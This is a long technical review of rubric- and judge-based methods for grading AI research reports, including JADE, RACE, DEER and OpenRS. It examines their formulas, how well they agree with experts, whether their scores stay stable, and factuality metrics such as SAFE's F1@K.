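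The average score across the systems tested was 42.6 per cent. Google's Gemini Deep Research came first with 57.1, followed by OpenAI's Shopping Research with 56.2. Lin and colleagues also divided each score by the logarithm of the report's length to reduce the advantage of writing more. On that measure, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, both with web search, scored higher than Gemini Deep Research, whose reports were more than twice as long.

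They conclude that today's systems fall well short of the 80 per cent or more expected of professional work. But JADE's formula can make 80 per cent impossible to reach. It divides the points earned for reasoning by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, including those of critical flaws. A report gains no points for avoiding these flaws, but their weights still increase the denominator. If the tumbler example included one flaw with a weight of −15, a perfect report would score 25 / 40, or 0.625. Tkachenko and colleagues' version of the formula avoids this by dividing by the sum of the positive weights alone.

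The same problem also affects the finding that systems are better at gathering facts than at reasoning. Evidence scores averaged 84.0 per cent and reasoning scores 50.5 per cent. Some of this gap must come from the scoring method, because a failed fact lowers the reasoning score through gating, and critical flaws cap it. The two scores also measure different things. A report gets full marks for evidence if all its facts are correct, but it needs to meet every checklist requirement to do well on reasoning.

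Some of the gap is probably real. On one query about market trends, a system scored 100 per cent for evidence and 5.3 per cent for reasoning, because it had collected accurate figures but done little with them. Checking the facts alone would not have revealed that failure.

GPT-4.1's results are harder to explain, because it scored 32.7 per cent with web search and 42.7 per cent without it. Its evidence score hardly changed, so nearly all of the drop came from its reasoning score. Search results may have led it to write worse reports, or JADE may have misjudged the reports. GPT-4.1 wasn't one of the six systems whose reports human experts graded, so their marks can't show which explanation is right.

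Lin and colleagues also rated the credibility of sources, though this rating isn't part of the final score. The average was 48.2 per cent, and they accuse systems of "citation laundering", or citing intermediaries instead of original documents. However, the rating depends on the web address. Government sites, university sites and large platforms such as TikTok get 1, while unrecognised sites get 0.25. A small factory's own website would probably get 0.25, even though it is the original source for the factory's minimum order.

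The order of the sources also affects the score, because the first counts twice as much as the second. A report that cites an unrecognised factory site and then a government page gets (0.25 + 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.5. If it cites the same two pages in the reverse order, it gets 0.75.

### Does JADE agree with experts?

The main evidence for JADE comes from 180 reports that six systems wrote on 30 tasks. Five experts graded the reports. For each item, Lin and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest marks and averaged the other three. They compared these averages with scores from several versions of JADE, all using GPT-5.

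| Version | Correlation with experts' scores | Correlation with experts' ranking | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.667 | 0.736 | 1.45% |
| Query checklist without skills | 0.769 | 0.758 | 1.45% |
| Report-specific layer only | 0.786 | 0.797 | 1.28% |
| Query checklist with skills | 0.844 | 0.800 | 1.35% |
| Full JADE | 0.858 | 0.862 | 1.12% |

Full JADE agreed with the experts much better than the plain judge did, and a query checklist with skills accounted for almost all of the improvement. The checklist and skills raised the correlation with the experts' scores from 0.667 to 0.844, and adding report-specific criteria raised it by only another 0.014. With 180 independent reports, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.844 would run from about 0.80 to 0.88. The comparison between the two versions is more precise than that interval implies because they graded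 the same reports, but a difference of 0.014 may still be due to chance.

The correlations with the experts' scores don't support Lin and colleagues' claim that the two layers together achieve more than the sum of their parts. Compared with the query checklist without skills, adding skills alone raised the correlation by 0.075, and using the report-specific layer alone raised it by 0.017. These gains add up to 0.092, slightly more than the 0.089 gained by full JADE.

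Their claim fits the rankings better. Skills raised the correlation with the experts' ranking by 0.042 over the basic checklist, and the report-specific layer raised it by 0.039, but full JADE raised it by 0.104. The report-specific layer therefore matters much more for the rankings. Someone choosing between two reports on tumblers needs the right order more than the right score, so the ranking results are probably the best evidence for combining the two kinds of criteria.

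A correlation across all 180 reports can mislead. If some tasks are harder than others, a judge can correlate well with the experts by giving lower scores to every report on a hard task, even if it ranks the six reports within each task poorly. A buyer would want to know how often JADE ranked the reports on a single task in the same order as the experts.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. The correlation between any two of them averaged 0.831, so JADE's 0.858 may look better than human. But JADE had the easier test, because averaging several experts removes some of their individual errors. If experts are equally reliable and make independent errors, the correlation between one expert and the average of k others is:

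r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.831 and k = 4, this gives about 0.89. By this estimate, JADE agreed with the panel slightly less than an additional expert would have.

If the expert graders shared an employer or training with the people who wrote the skills, they may also have looked for the same things in a report. Buyers elsewhere may look for different things.

JADE's scores were also closer to the experts'. The plain judge's scores averaged 80.1 per cent and the experts' 48.5 per cent, a gap of 31.6 points, which full JADE reduced to 15.0. Part of this reduction must be arithmetic, since multiplying two fractions and removing marks through gating can only lower a score. The correlations are better evidence, because subtracting the same number of points from every report wouldn't change them.

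Full JADE still did much better than the plain GPT-5 judge when it used other models, reaching 0.827 with GPT-4.1 and 0.841 with Gemini 3 Flash. The choice of model affected the results about as much as the report-specific layer did.

Checking facts on the web raises JADE's cost from about 5.7 to 12.6 cents per report and its correlation with the experts' scores from 0.844 to 0.858. Grading one system three times on all 150 queries would cost about $57 with these checks and $26 without them. For most evaluators the extra $31 is a small price, particularly if a single false certificate could lead someone to the wrong supplier.

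### Are the scores stable?

Lin and colleagues define stability as agreement with experts, and say that their experiments validate JADE's resolution of the stability-adaptivity dilemma. By that definition, it isn't clear there was a dilemma to resolve. The report-specific layer alone agreed with experts better than the basic query checklist (0.786 against 0.769), so it would count as the more stable of the two, even though its questions change with every report. Agreement with experts is a good reason to use JADE, but it doesn't show that two reports were graded on the same criteria or that a second grading would give the same score.

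Lin and colleagues also argue that JADE is stable because the query alone determines which skills apply, so the same query always produces the same query checklist. The same skills provide the same guidance, but a model can still write different questions from it. In Gerek and colleagues' coding study, rewriting the rubrics changed scores far more than regrading did.

If the model writes a new query checklist for each report, Report A might have to state the full landed cost while Report B has to state only the freight. Then even the supposedly shared part of JADE would differ between reports. An evaluator can avoid this by generating the checklist once and reusing it for every system, but the published formulas and prompts don't include that step.

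Scores varied little between runs, by 1.12 per cent for full JADE and 1.45 per cent for the plain judge. Surprisingly, they varied less with the report-specific layer alone than with the query checklist with skills, though one might expect questions that depend on the report to make scores less steady. The model may identify the same major claims each time, or three runs may be too few to show a difference this small.

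JADE's lower scores could also explain most of the drop in variation. If the variation is in percentage points, the plain judge's 1.45 points is 1.8 per cent of its average score of 80.1, and JADE's 1.12 points is also 1.8 per cent of its average of 63.5. Relative to its scores, JADE would be no steadier than the plain judge.

The scores of individual reports may also vary by more than these figures. If the figures describe a system's average over 30 tasks, and the errors on different tasks are independent, a single report's score would vary by about 6 points (1.12 × √30). Errors of that size matter little in a comparison of two systems over many tasks, but they could change which of two tumbler reports ranks higher.

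Web verification adds variation that three runs close together won't reveal. The fact-checker uses current information, so the currency conversion in the same report might fail in January and pass in March. Lin and colleagues consider live checking a strength, and it is one for a buyer about to place an order. In a benchmark, though, a system graded in March hasn't taken quite the same test as one graded in January. Saving the web pages along with the checklist would reduce the problem, but the evidence would then go out of date.

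### Does JADE work outside business?

Lin and colleagues also tested JADE on 474 difficult medical questions from HealthBench, for which physicians had already written criteria. Across all the questions, the rank correlation between scores from JADE's checklists and scores from the physicians' criteria was 0.154 without skills and 0.228 with them. Even the higher correlation is weak, so replacing the physicians' criteria with JADE would often produce a different ranking.

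The correlation between JADE's scores and the physicians' rose to 0.379 when Lin and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of cases where the two disagreed most, and to 0.530 when they removed 20 per cent. Removing cases this way raises the correlation between almost any two sets of scores. They explain that the removed cases involved specialised details, such as exact drug doses. Excluding such cases would be reasonable if someone had identified them before looking at the scores, but Lin and colleagues used the scores to select them.

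A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread and have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum is then proportional to 1 + r, and the variance of their difference to 1 − r. Removing the 20 per cent of cases with the largest differences leaves the variance of the sum unchanged but cuts the variance of the difference to about 44 per cent of what it was. The new correlation is:

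r′ = ((1 + r) − 0.44(1 − r)) / ((1 + r) + 0.44(1 − r))

If the original correlation were 0, removing the cases would raise it to 0.39. Starting from 0.228, it would rise to about 0.57, which is higher than the 0.530 that Lin and colleagues report. Removing cases could therefore account for the whole increase. The same effect appears in their smaller sample of 175 cases, where the correlation for a baseline with none of JADE's structure rose from 0.075 to 0.314 after they removed 49 cases.

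In that smaller sample, the skills again mattered much more than fact-checking. Full JADE had a correlation of 0.270 on all 175 cases, which fell to 0.247 without fact-checking and to 0.061 without the skills.

Across the 474 medical cases, skills improved agreement in five of seven themes, including emergency referrals and global health, but reduced it in the other two, expressing uncertainty and asking the user for more information. Written guidance may be less useful in those two because the right answer depends on how much the user has already said.

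The skills for HealthBench also came from experts only indirectly. For each theme, Lin and colleagues took about 20 cases and had a model summarise the principles behind the physicians' criteria. If those cases were also among the 474 in the test, JADE's skills were partly based on the criteria it was meant to match. The emergency referrals theme had only 34 test cases, so 20 would be more than half.

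JADE did much better on DR.BENCH, a benchmark covering ten professional fields, with a correlation of 0.736. The skills again came from the benchmark's own rubrics. Both tests therefore show how JADE performs in fields where experts have already written criteria for similar tasks. In a new field, an evaluator would first have to find experts to write them.

### Limits and later discussion

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and skills take expert effort to write, and that JADE may work less well in highly specialised fields such as medicine and education. JADE also depends on the quality of the rubric and the judge, and its many steps make it complicated to run. BizBench mostly gives systems a single, often vague request, which favours systems that write a long report immediately over those that ask questions first. A system that asked the tumbler buyer how many units they needed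 might eventually give better advice, but its first reply would contain little to grade.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of JADE. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe it as a sign that a hybrid approach can work, but they didn't run it themselves. JADE's judge still answers a list of yes/no questions, part of which now comes from the report, although the survey describes the report-specific layer as a replacement for checking a rubric item by item.

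Lin and colleagues have published code and data, so outsiders can repeat some of the work. But for business reasons, they have released only a basic version of the skills. If a team used that version and found weaker agreement with experts, it couldn't tell whether the cause was JADE's method or the missing guidance.

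## What other ways of combining them have been tried?

JADE writes part of its checklist after reading each report, which few other designs do. Most vary the criteria by task but apply the same criteria to every report on a given task. Their fixed parts range from four broad dimensions to 101 detailed items.

### Broad dimensions for all tasks, criteria for each one

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, with a grading method called RACE. RACE always judges comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task, a judge model weights these dimensions several times, and RACE averages the weights. The model then writes weighted criteria within each dimension. For the tumbler request, a comprehensiveness criterion might be whether the report includes shipping costs, and a depth criterion might be whether it explains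 why the importer's higher price is worth paying.

The judge reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion. The final score compares the two totals:

Score = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

A report as good as the reference scores 0.5. If the reference earns 8 points and the report earns 6, the score is 6/14, or 0.43. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time tended to give every report high marks. The references came from Google's Gemini Deep Research, so Gemini's own reports would be expected to score near the halfway mark, and they scored 48.9 out of 100.

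To test RACE, the researchers had four systems write reports on 50 of the tasks, and three experts graded the reports on each task. The table shows how often each version of the method ranked a pair of reports in the same order as an expert did.

| Version | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Plain judge | 58.9% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
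| Full RACE | 71.3% |
| One expert with another | 68.4% |

Writing criteria for each task added 3 points. If each expert's marks gave a preference for all six pairs of reports on a task, there were 900 comparisons, and 3 points is 27 of them. Many of those comparisons involve the same reports, so the difference could be due to chance. Removing the reference lowered the score by 4.8 points. Swapping the order in which the judge saw the two reports lowered it by 1.8, and removing all the weights lowered it by only 0.2. RACE is a clear improvement on a plain judge, but it kept most of that improvement with fixed criteria.

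*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps four similar dimensions and has a model add one to three more for each task. For a comparison of countries' policies, the model added "Metric Utility" and "Comparative Synthesis". It then wrote weighted criteria for every dimension and scored each report on them. Du and colleagues call RACE's criteria adaptive, but Wang and colleagues don't count its dimensions as adaptive, because RACE uses the same four for every task.

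Wang and colleagues tested nine commercial systems, and all of them scored lowest on the task-specific dimensions. Gemini, the best of them, got at least 9.0 out of 10 on each general dimension and 8.0 on the task-specific ones. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed dimensions miss something. But the lower scores may only mean that the task-specific criteria were stricter, and a fixed rubric can be strict too.

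The spread of the scores is better evidence. If the four general dimensions count equally, five of the nine systems have averages within 0.1 of one another. On the task-specific dimensions, the same five range from 5.9 to 6.7. However, insight, one of the general dimensions, spreads them further, from 6.6 to 7.9. The researchers compared their separate fact-checker with human experts but didn't do the same for these quality scores, so it isn't clear that the extra dimensions rank the five better.

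The systems kept the same ranking in three runs, and the standard deviation of each system's average score was at most 0.08. These results provide little evidence about the effect of regenerating the rubric, because the model that wrote the criteria ran at a low temperature with a fixed random seed, which would tend to produce much the same criteria each time. Averaging over 100 tasks would also hide changes on single reports. When GPT-5 scored the reports, seven of the nine systems kept their ranks, though every system's score was more than 2 points lower.

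### A stored rubric for each type of task

In *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026), even the broad dimensions can change from one type of task to another. A model reads a description of the task and writes five dimensions, each with descriptions of five levels of performance. The system reuses this rubric for every attempt at the same type of task, and Ding reports that this cuts the cost of calling the model by more than 95 per cent. AdaRubric grades the steps that AI agents take, not reports. For repairing software, its dimensions included understanding the problem, finding the right part of the code, and changing no more than necessary.

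Ding measured how well automated scores on web-browsing tasks correlated with human rankings. The correlation was 0.51 with a generic fixed rubric, 0.65 with a fixed template for the domain, and 0.72 with a rubric that a model wrote for the task. Switching from generic to domain-specific dimensions therefore raised the correlation twice as much as having a model tailor them further. Changes to how the system weighted and filtered the scores raised it to 0.79.

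How the judge worked also mattered. In a separate test, a judge that considered only helpfulness, fluency and safety reached 0.68 when it reasoned step by step and made as many calls as AdaRubric, slightly better than the domain template's result.

One of Ding's filters sets a minimum score for each dimension, because a weighted average can hide a serious failure. Suppose an agent scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. If reasoning carries 30 per cent of the weight, the average is still 3.8 out of 5. Report A, with its untested lid, could pass in the same way because its table is good. A minimum score for safety would prevent that if the judge noticed the problem.

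Five experts rated the completeness of AdaRubric's rubrics at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for expert-written rubrics and 1.6 for the generic one. The model sometimes left out specialised requirements, such as handling CAPTCHAs. Its rubrics also depend on the task description. In a pilot with 30 altered descriptions, the correlation with human rankings fell by 0.04 to 0.06.

### The same items with different advice

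*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fixes much more of the rubric. A panel of experts drew on 80 published standards for research and professional writing to produce 101 items, which the judge scores from 1 to 10 for every report. The items are the same for all 50 tasks, and only a page of advice to the judge changes. One expert writes the advice for each task, listing what an adequate report should contain as statements the judge can check against the text, and a second expert reviews the list.

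For the tumbler request, a fixed item might be whether the evidence supports the main recommendation. The advice could add that safety tests should cover every part that touches the drink. The judge would still score both reports on the same item, but the advice would give it a reason to check whether the tests covered the lid.

Han and colleagues tested the parts one at a time on 45 reports, each rated by two experts. The table gives averages for five judge models. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the judges agree with one another, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

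| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions as well | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| The 101 items as well | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Expert advice on the task as well | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The 101 items did not help until the judges also had the advice. Without the advice, judges with the detailed list agreed with one another less than judges with no list. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more specific criteria make a rubric more reliable. A judge that doesn't know the subject may just be guessing on many of the items.

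The benefit of the advice resembles that of the scoring guides in Lin's exam experiment, which helped mainly by giving the judges the right answer. DEER's tasks started as difficult exam questions. Experts looked at each question, its answer and the reasoning behind it before turning it into a request for a report, and the same experts wrote the advice. A request for tumbler suppliers has no official answer on which to base such advice.

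Han and colleagues doubt that scores can be compared across tasks when the criteria change with the task, as RACE's do, and they present fixed items as the remedy. This is only a partial remedy, because DEER keeps the names of its items constant while part of the standard behind them still varies. A score of 7 for sound analysis depends on what the judge was advised to expect, which differs between a report on history and one on physics. Two reports on the same task are still judged by the same standard.

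### Learning what a type of report should contain

Experts could also look for criteria in existing work. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from DeepResearchEval, appeared in October and covers Chinese financial research. The researchers collected 3,079 professional reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate and what they are worth. A model listed the questions each report answers, matched those that recur across reports of the same type, and turned them into requirements that name no company or date.

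For oil and gas producers, one recurring question is which capabilities give a company an advantage over similar companies, and whether that advantage can last. The rubric breaks this question into three required results with nine yes/no checks. One of the results is a comparison with named competitors. A report that gives only an industry average earns nothing for that result, because it substitutes the average for the required comparison.

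A typical professional report covered only 54 per cent of the questions for its type. Three reports together covered 79 per cent, and ten covered 96 per cent. A grader that derives its criteria from one report, even a good one, may therefore miss about half of what other professionals would include.

The missing questions also affect how systems rank. Wang and colleagues rescored ten AI systems using only the questions covered by the professional report from which they had drawn the task. Scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and Kendall's τ between the new ranking and the original was 0.60. When they instead removed the same number of questions at random, τ was 0.81.

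Two judge models agreed on 85.4 per cent of the yes/no checks, and their rankings of the ten systems correlated at τ = 0.87. When the researchers deleted the passages that answered a question, one judge's average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21. Adding irrelevant or repeated text did not detectably raise scores, though the test was too small to rule out a gain of less than about 3 points.

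These scores measure only whether a report contains the expected analysis, so a comparison with named competitors passes even if its figures are false. The researchers also tried ten general rules for spotting flawed arguments, but the judges barely agreed on when a report broke one. For a rule about how a report qualifies its sources, one judge found violations on 341 questions and the other on 25, with only 8 in common. The judges agreed much better on requirements that state exactly what a report should contain.

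A rubric built from recurring questions favours common concerns. The researchers generally drop a question if fewer than three reports address it. If most professional buyers overlooked the lids of tumblers, a rubric based on their reports would omit lids too. Wang and colleagues haven't compared their rubrics with ones that a model writes for each task, so they haven't shown that using reports produces better rubrics.

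### Finding missing criteria by comparing attempts

In *RubricCraft* (October 2026), Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric by comparing several attempts at the same task. They tested the method on spreadsheets. In one example, a user asks for a column of totals. The first attempt inserts formulas, and the second pastes in the correct numbers. A rubric that checks only whether the totals are right gives both full marks, although the pasted numbers won't update if the user later corrects a sales figure. Comparing the two spreadsheets reveals the missing criterion, so nobody has to think of it in advance.

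RubricCraft starts with a draft rubric and one or more attempts by AI agents. A judge gives every attempt a verdict on every criterion, with evidence. The system then looks for four faults:

- Good attempts fail a criterion because it asks for something the task doesn't require.
- Attempts differ in an important way that no criterion covers.
- Every attempt gets the same verdict on a criterion.
- The judge can't decide a criterion from the available evidence.

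A model edits the faulty criteria, and the system tests the new version. Once the system accepts a rubric, it uses that rubric unchanged for all later grading. This automates what participants in Shankar and colleagues' study did when they thought of new criteria while grading.

The finished rubrics passed 29.5 per cent of 312 wrong spreadsheets, while rubrics that the same model wrote without this process passed 42.6 per cent. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way the first draft was written rather than to the repairs. When drafting for RubricCraft, the model had a better prompt and could see how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original, which it couldn't see when writing the other rubrics. On one model's outputs, the unrepaired drafts passed 32.7 per cent of the wrong spreadsheets, which is within the range of 29.5 to 35.2 per cent that the finished rubrics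 passed over three gradings.

Most of those rubrics had been checked against only one attempt, so there was nothing to compare it with. A second version used outputs from three different models and changed 29 of 259 rubrics. The single-attempt version had accepted the drafts of 20 of those 29 without changes. AI reviewers examined 19 of these 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found that the supposedly correct spreadsheet was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

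One of the harmful repairs was to accept a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing attempts can reveal a fault only if at least one attempt avoids it. If neither tumbler report mentioned the lid, comparing them would not prompt the system to check for it. The audit shows that the method can find real gaps, but not that it would improve grading on new work, because the reviewers were AI agents looking at the same outputs that had prompted the repairs.

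### Fixed criteria applied by comparison

*CompareDR*, published in November, fixes its criteria before grading but applies some of them to pairs of reports. It has 1,099 criteria for 40 research tasks. Of these, 776 are requirements that the judge scores for each report separately, and most concern whether the report does what the user asked. The other 323 are guidelines for comparing two reports, mainly on their reasoning, how well they bring findings together, and how easy they are to read. Models drafted the criteria, largely from existing benchmarks, and three people reviewed them.

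The comparisons help with qualities that are hard to define in advance. One report on older consumers in Japan estimates the market's size under different assumptions, and another groups the consumers by need. An evaluator can't easily say beforehand which analysis deserves a 4 and which a 5, but a judge can compare how much each does to answer the question. A guideline of this kind would let a judge weigh Report A's five factories against Report B's case for one importer, without deciding beforehand that a good report must compare three suppliers.

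CompareDR keeps the judge's question the same but adapts the evidence to the reports. For each guideline, a model finds the relevant passages in both reports and notes how they differ, and the judge can ask for a web check of an important claim.

On 80 pairs of reports, CompareDR agreed with human preferences 69 times. The same judge model, reading both reports without CompareDR's added steps, agreed 67 times, and a difference of two pairs could easily be chance. The separate requirements alone agreed on 62 pairs and the comparisons alone on 66, neither better than the judge model alone. Including the results of the web checks in the scores left the total at 69. CompareDR also identified none of the seven pairs that people had called a tie.

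A second test produced a larger difference. The researchers revised reports to make them better, worse or no different, and people confirmed the direction of each change. CompareDR recognised 32 of 40 improvements, while RACE recognised 12 and a version of CompareDR that scored one report at a time on the same points recognised only 6. Of the 40 changes that made a report worse, CompareDR recognised 19 and RACE 20. The researchers used these same reports to choose each method's cut-off for "no different", so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Still, the gap between 32 and 6 suggests that the way a judge applies a criterion can matter as much as its content.

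### Fixed principles that produce criteria for each pair

The *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), or OpenRS, appeared in February. It fixes neither the criteria nor the dimensions. What stays the same is a "meta-rubric", a set of instructions for writing rubrics that covers which kinds of criteria to prefer, how to weight them and which failures are unacceptable. Given two responses, a model first lists the important differences between them and then writes weighted criteria for that pair. The judge compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to 2 if it is much better. The overall preference is the weighted average:

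Preference = Σ(wᵢ × vᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here vᵢ is the comparison on criterion i. Suppose the system reads both tumbler reports and writes three criteria. Report A gets −2 on whether safety tests cover the whole tumbler (weight 3), 0 on shipping estimates (weight 2), where the reports are equal, and 2 on the choice of suppliers (weight 1). The preference is (−6 + 0 + 2) / 6, or −0.67, so Report B wins. If a third report then competes with Report B, the system writes new criteria, which may not cover the lid.

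Jia and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench v2 and the Chinese part of PPE, two sets of human-labelled chatbot responses.

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Sees both responses but doesn't list the differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Writes criteria from the query alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
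| Uses the first draft of the meta-rubric | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Reading the responses before writing criteria raised accuracy by 4.5 and 6.8 points, which is some of the best evidence that criteria improve when their writer can see them first. But the fixed meta-rubric mattered at least as much. The researchers refined it by having a model edit it repeatedly and testing each version against about 2,000 human preferences. Going back to the expert's first draft lowered accuracy by 5.3 and 7.7 points.

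It isn't clear that the advantage carries over to long reports. CompareDR tested OpenRS on its 80 pairs with the same judge model, and OpenRS agreed with people on 63, four fewer than the plain judge. The sample is small, and OpenRS's meta-rubric came from shorter responses. Two chatbot answers often differ by a single mistake, whereas two research reports may differ in hundreds of ways, most of them unimportant.

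### The facts to check still come from the report

Several of these designs apply the same criteria to every report on a task but also check the claims each report makes. DEER extracts a report's claims and checks them against the pages the report cites. If a sentence has no citation but depends on an earlier sentence that has one, DEER checks it against the earlier sentence's source. DeepResearch Bench counts how many of a report's citations support its statements. DeepResearchEval's fact-checker searches the web for evidence on each claim, whether or not the report cites anything.

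In these systems, as in JADE, each report's content partly determines what it is graded on. DeepResearchEval found that 76.4 per cent of the statements it checked in DeepSeek's reports were right, and 76.6 per cent of those in Gemini's. But the fact-checker examined an average of 25 statements per DeepSeek report and 87 per Gemini report. The average Gemini report had more than three times as many correct statements, and more than twice as many wrong ones. Which is better depends on whether the reader wants a short list of suppliers or a long one.

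DeepResearchEval keeps these results separate from its quality score, while JADE multiplies the two. Keeping them separate makes it easier to see where a difference comes from. It also means a false claim doesn't lower the marks for the argument that depends on it.

### Where to draw the line

In their survey of rubrics, published in June, Chen and colleagues propose keeping the abstract dimensions constant and letting the detailed items change. RACE already works roughly like this within a benchmark, and DEER does something similar through its advice to the judge. Chen and colleagues admit that nobody has a principled rule for where the constant part should end.

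RACE did almost as well with one set of criteria for all tasks as with criteria written for each task. AdaRubric gained more from using a template for the domain than from tailoring it further. DEER's fixed items helped only with expert advice on each task. The teams used different tasks, judges and measures of success, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

Keeping the dimensions constant also doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable. If "safety" is a fixed dimension but the judge asks about the lid for Report A and the steel body for Report B, the two safety scores measure different things. Most of the designs avoid this problem by changing the detailed items only between tasks.

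So most evaluations that their designers call adaptive adapt to the task rather than the report. They can include a criterion about lids if a person or model thinks of it beforehand, or if an earlier attempt shows it is needed. Only JADE writes criteria for a single report, and only OpenRS writes them for a particular pair.

| Design | What all reports on a task share | What depends on a single report |
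|---|---|---|
| RACE | Four dimensions, criteria and weights for the task, and a reference report | No criteria; a separate test checks its citations |
| DeepResearchEval | Four general dimensions, one to three for the task, and all criteria | No criteria; a separate test checks its facts |
| AdaRubric | Five dimensions stored for the type of task | How much each of the agent's steps counts towards a dimension |
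| DEER | 101 items used for every task, and expert advice for this one | No items; which claims the system verifies |
| RubricAtlas | Questions and checks for the type of report | Only the passages the judge reads as evidence |
| RubricCraft | Criteria tested on earlier attempts and then frozen | Nothing, once the rubric is frozen |
| CompareDR | Frozen requirements and guidelines for comparison | No criteria; which passages and claims the judge examines |
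| OpenRS | The meta-rubric and any checks that follow from the query | The criteria, which depend on both reports in a pair |
| JADE | Expert guides, and a checklist for the query if the evaluator reuses it | A second checklist and the facts to verify |

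## Can scores be compared when each report faces different questions?

In JADE, a model writes part of the checklist from the report itself, so the report's author influences the questions it faces. A report that makes only safe claims gets easier questions than one that commits to a claim that is hard to prove.

Gerek and colleagues could compare how their three rubrics for a coding task ranked the same patches. But a checklist that applies to only one report gives a single score, so it can't produce a ranking.

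### How a report can gain by saying less

JADE multiplies a reasoning score by an evidence score. Suppose Report A has the same three questions and three claims as before, but this time the factory did test the lid. Report A correctly says that the whole tumbler passed its safety tests, but the test report is a poor scan, and the fact-checker gives the claim only 0.6. That is above the 0.5 threshold, so Report A keeps its marks on the question about whether the tests justify the top ranking.

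Now suppose the author deletes the claim. The question about the ranking goes with it, and the model writes nothing to replace either.

| | With the claim | Without the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | (10 + 2.5 + 10) / 25 = 0.90 | (10 + 2.5) / 15 = 0.83 |
| Evidence | (0.6 + 1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.83 | (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95 |
| Final score | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The score rises even though the report has lost a true fact that the buyer needs. Reasoning falls a little because Report A no longer gets credit for a question it passed, but Evidence rises by more because the least certain claim no longer lowers the average. If the model did write replacements and Report A fully passed them, the score would rise further, to 0.87.

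These figures use a plain average for the evidence score, as in the ICML version of Lin and colleagues' paper. That version also divides the reasoning points by the positive weights alone, so a perfect report can score 1 even when its checklist includes critical flaws.

A shared criterion can remove the incentive to leave things out. Suppose the query's checklist also gives a weight of 10 to including the claim that the safety tests covered every part of the tumbler. Report A would then score 0.77 with the claim and 0.48 without it. But somebody has to think of that criterion beforehand, and JADE has a second checklist because people don't always do so.

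### Counting what a report leaves out

JADE's evidence score is a form of precision, the share of a report's claims that are correct. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) also measures precision, by splitting a biography into short claims and calculating the share that a reference source supports. An answer can score well on either measure by claiming very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model gets a perfect score by stating one safe fact.

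The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the facts a good answer should contain that this answer does contain. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets a target number of facts, K. If an answer makes S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then:

Precision = S / (S + N)

Recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

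F1@K is low if either precision or recall is low. With a target of 10 facts, an answer that makes only one claim, and gets it right, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so its F1@K is 0.18. An answer that makes ten claims and gets eight right scores 0.8.

SAFE's recall depends on the number of facts in an answer, regardless of which facts they are. Ten correct facts about the colours of tumblers could earn full recall if the judge considered them relevant. SAFE tries to discard irrelevant claims, but according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), VeriScore's developers, whose method came later, objected that this step also discards many checkable claims.

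Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) note in *Beyond Precision* that SAFE's target also depends on the systems being tested, because it is the median number of claims made by a group of models. If those models all wrote shorter answers, an unchanged answer could score higher. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) still uses F1@K but calculates recall from a fixed set of correct facts.

Jafari and colleagues' method is a current successor to FActScore and SAFE. It retrieves documents about the question and has a model extract short facts from them. A judge rates each fact for relevance to the question and importance to the topic, and the method combines these ratings into a weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer includes, divided by the total weight of all the facts. Suppose the tumbler request has three facts about a factory: that it tested its lids (weight 1), what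 its landed cost is (0.75) and which colours it offers (0.25). A report that includes only the last two has a plain recall of 0.67 but a weighted recall of 0.5.

They tested six fairly small or old models on three sets of prompts. They conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall, but on one set, LongFact, half the models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall on that set (44.4 per cent) and the lowest precision (28.6 per cent), because it made about eight claims for every fact on the list. On biographies, no model's precision exceeded 14.1 per cent. A claim counts as unsupported if the retrieved documents don't mention it, so some of the unsupported claims may well have been true.

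A list of expected facts also works badly when many different answers are equally good. A report can recommend five good factories, none of which are on the list. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) handles this with "flexible lists", which require an answer to include a minimum number of the options. Its benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see. The best model scored 58.7 per cent.

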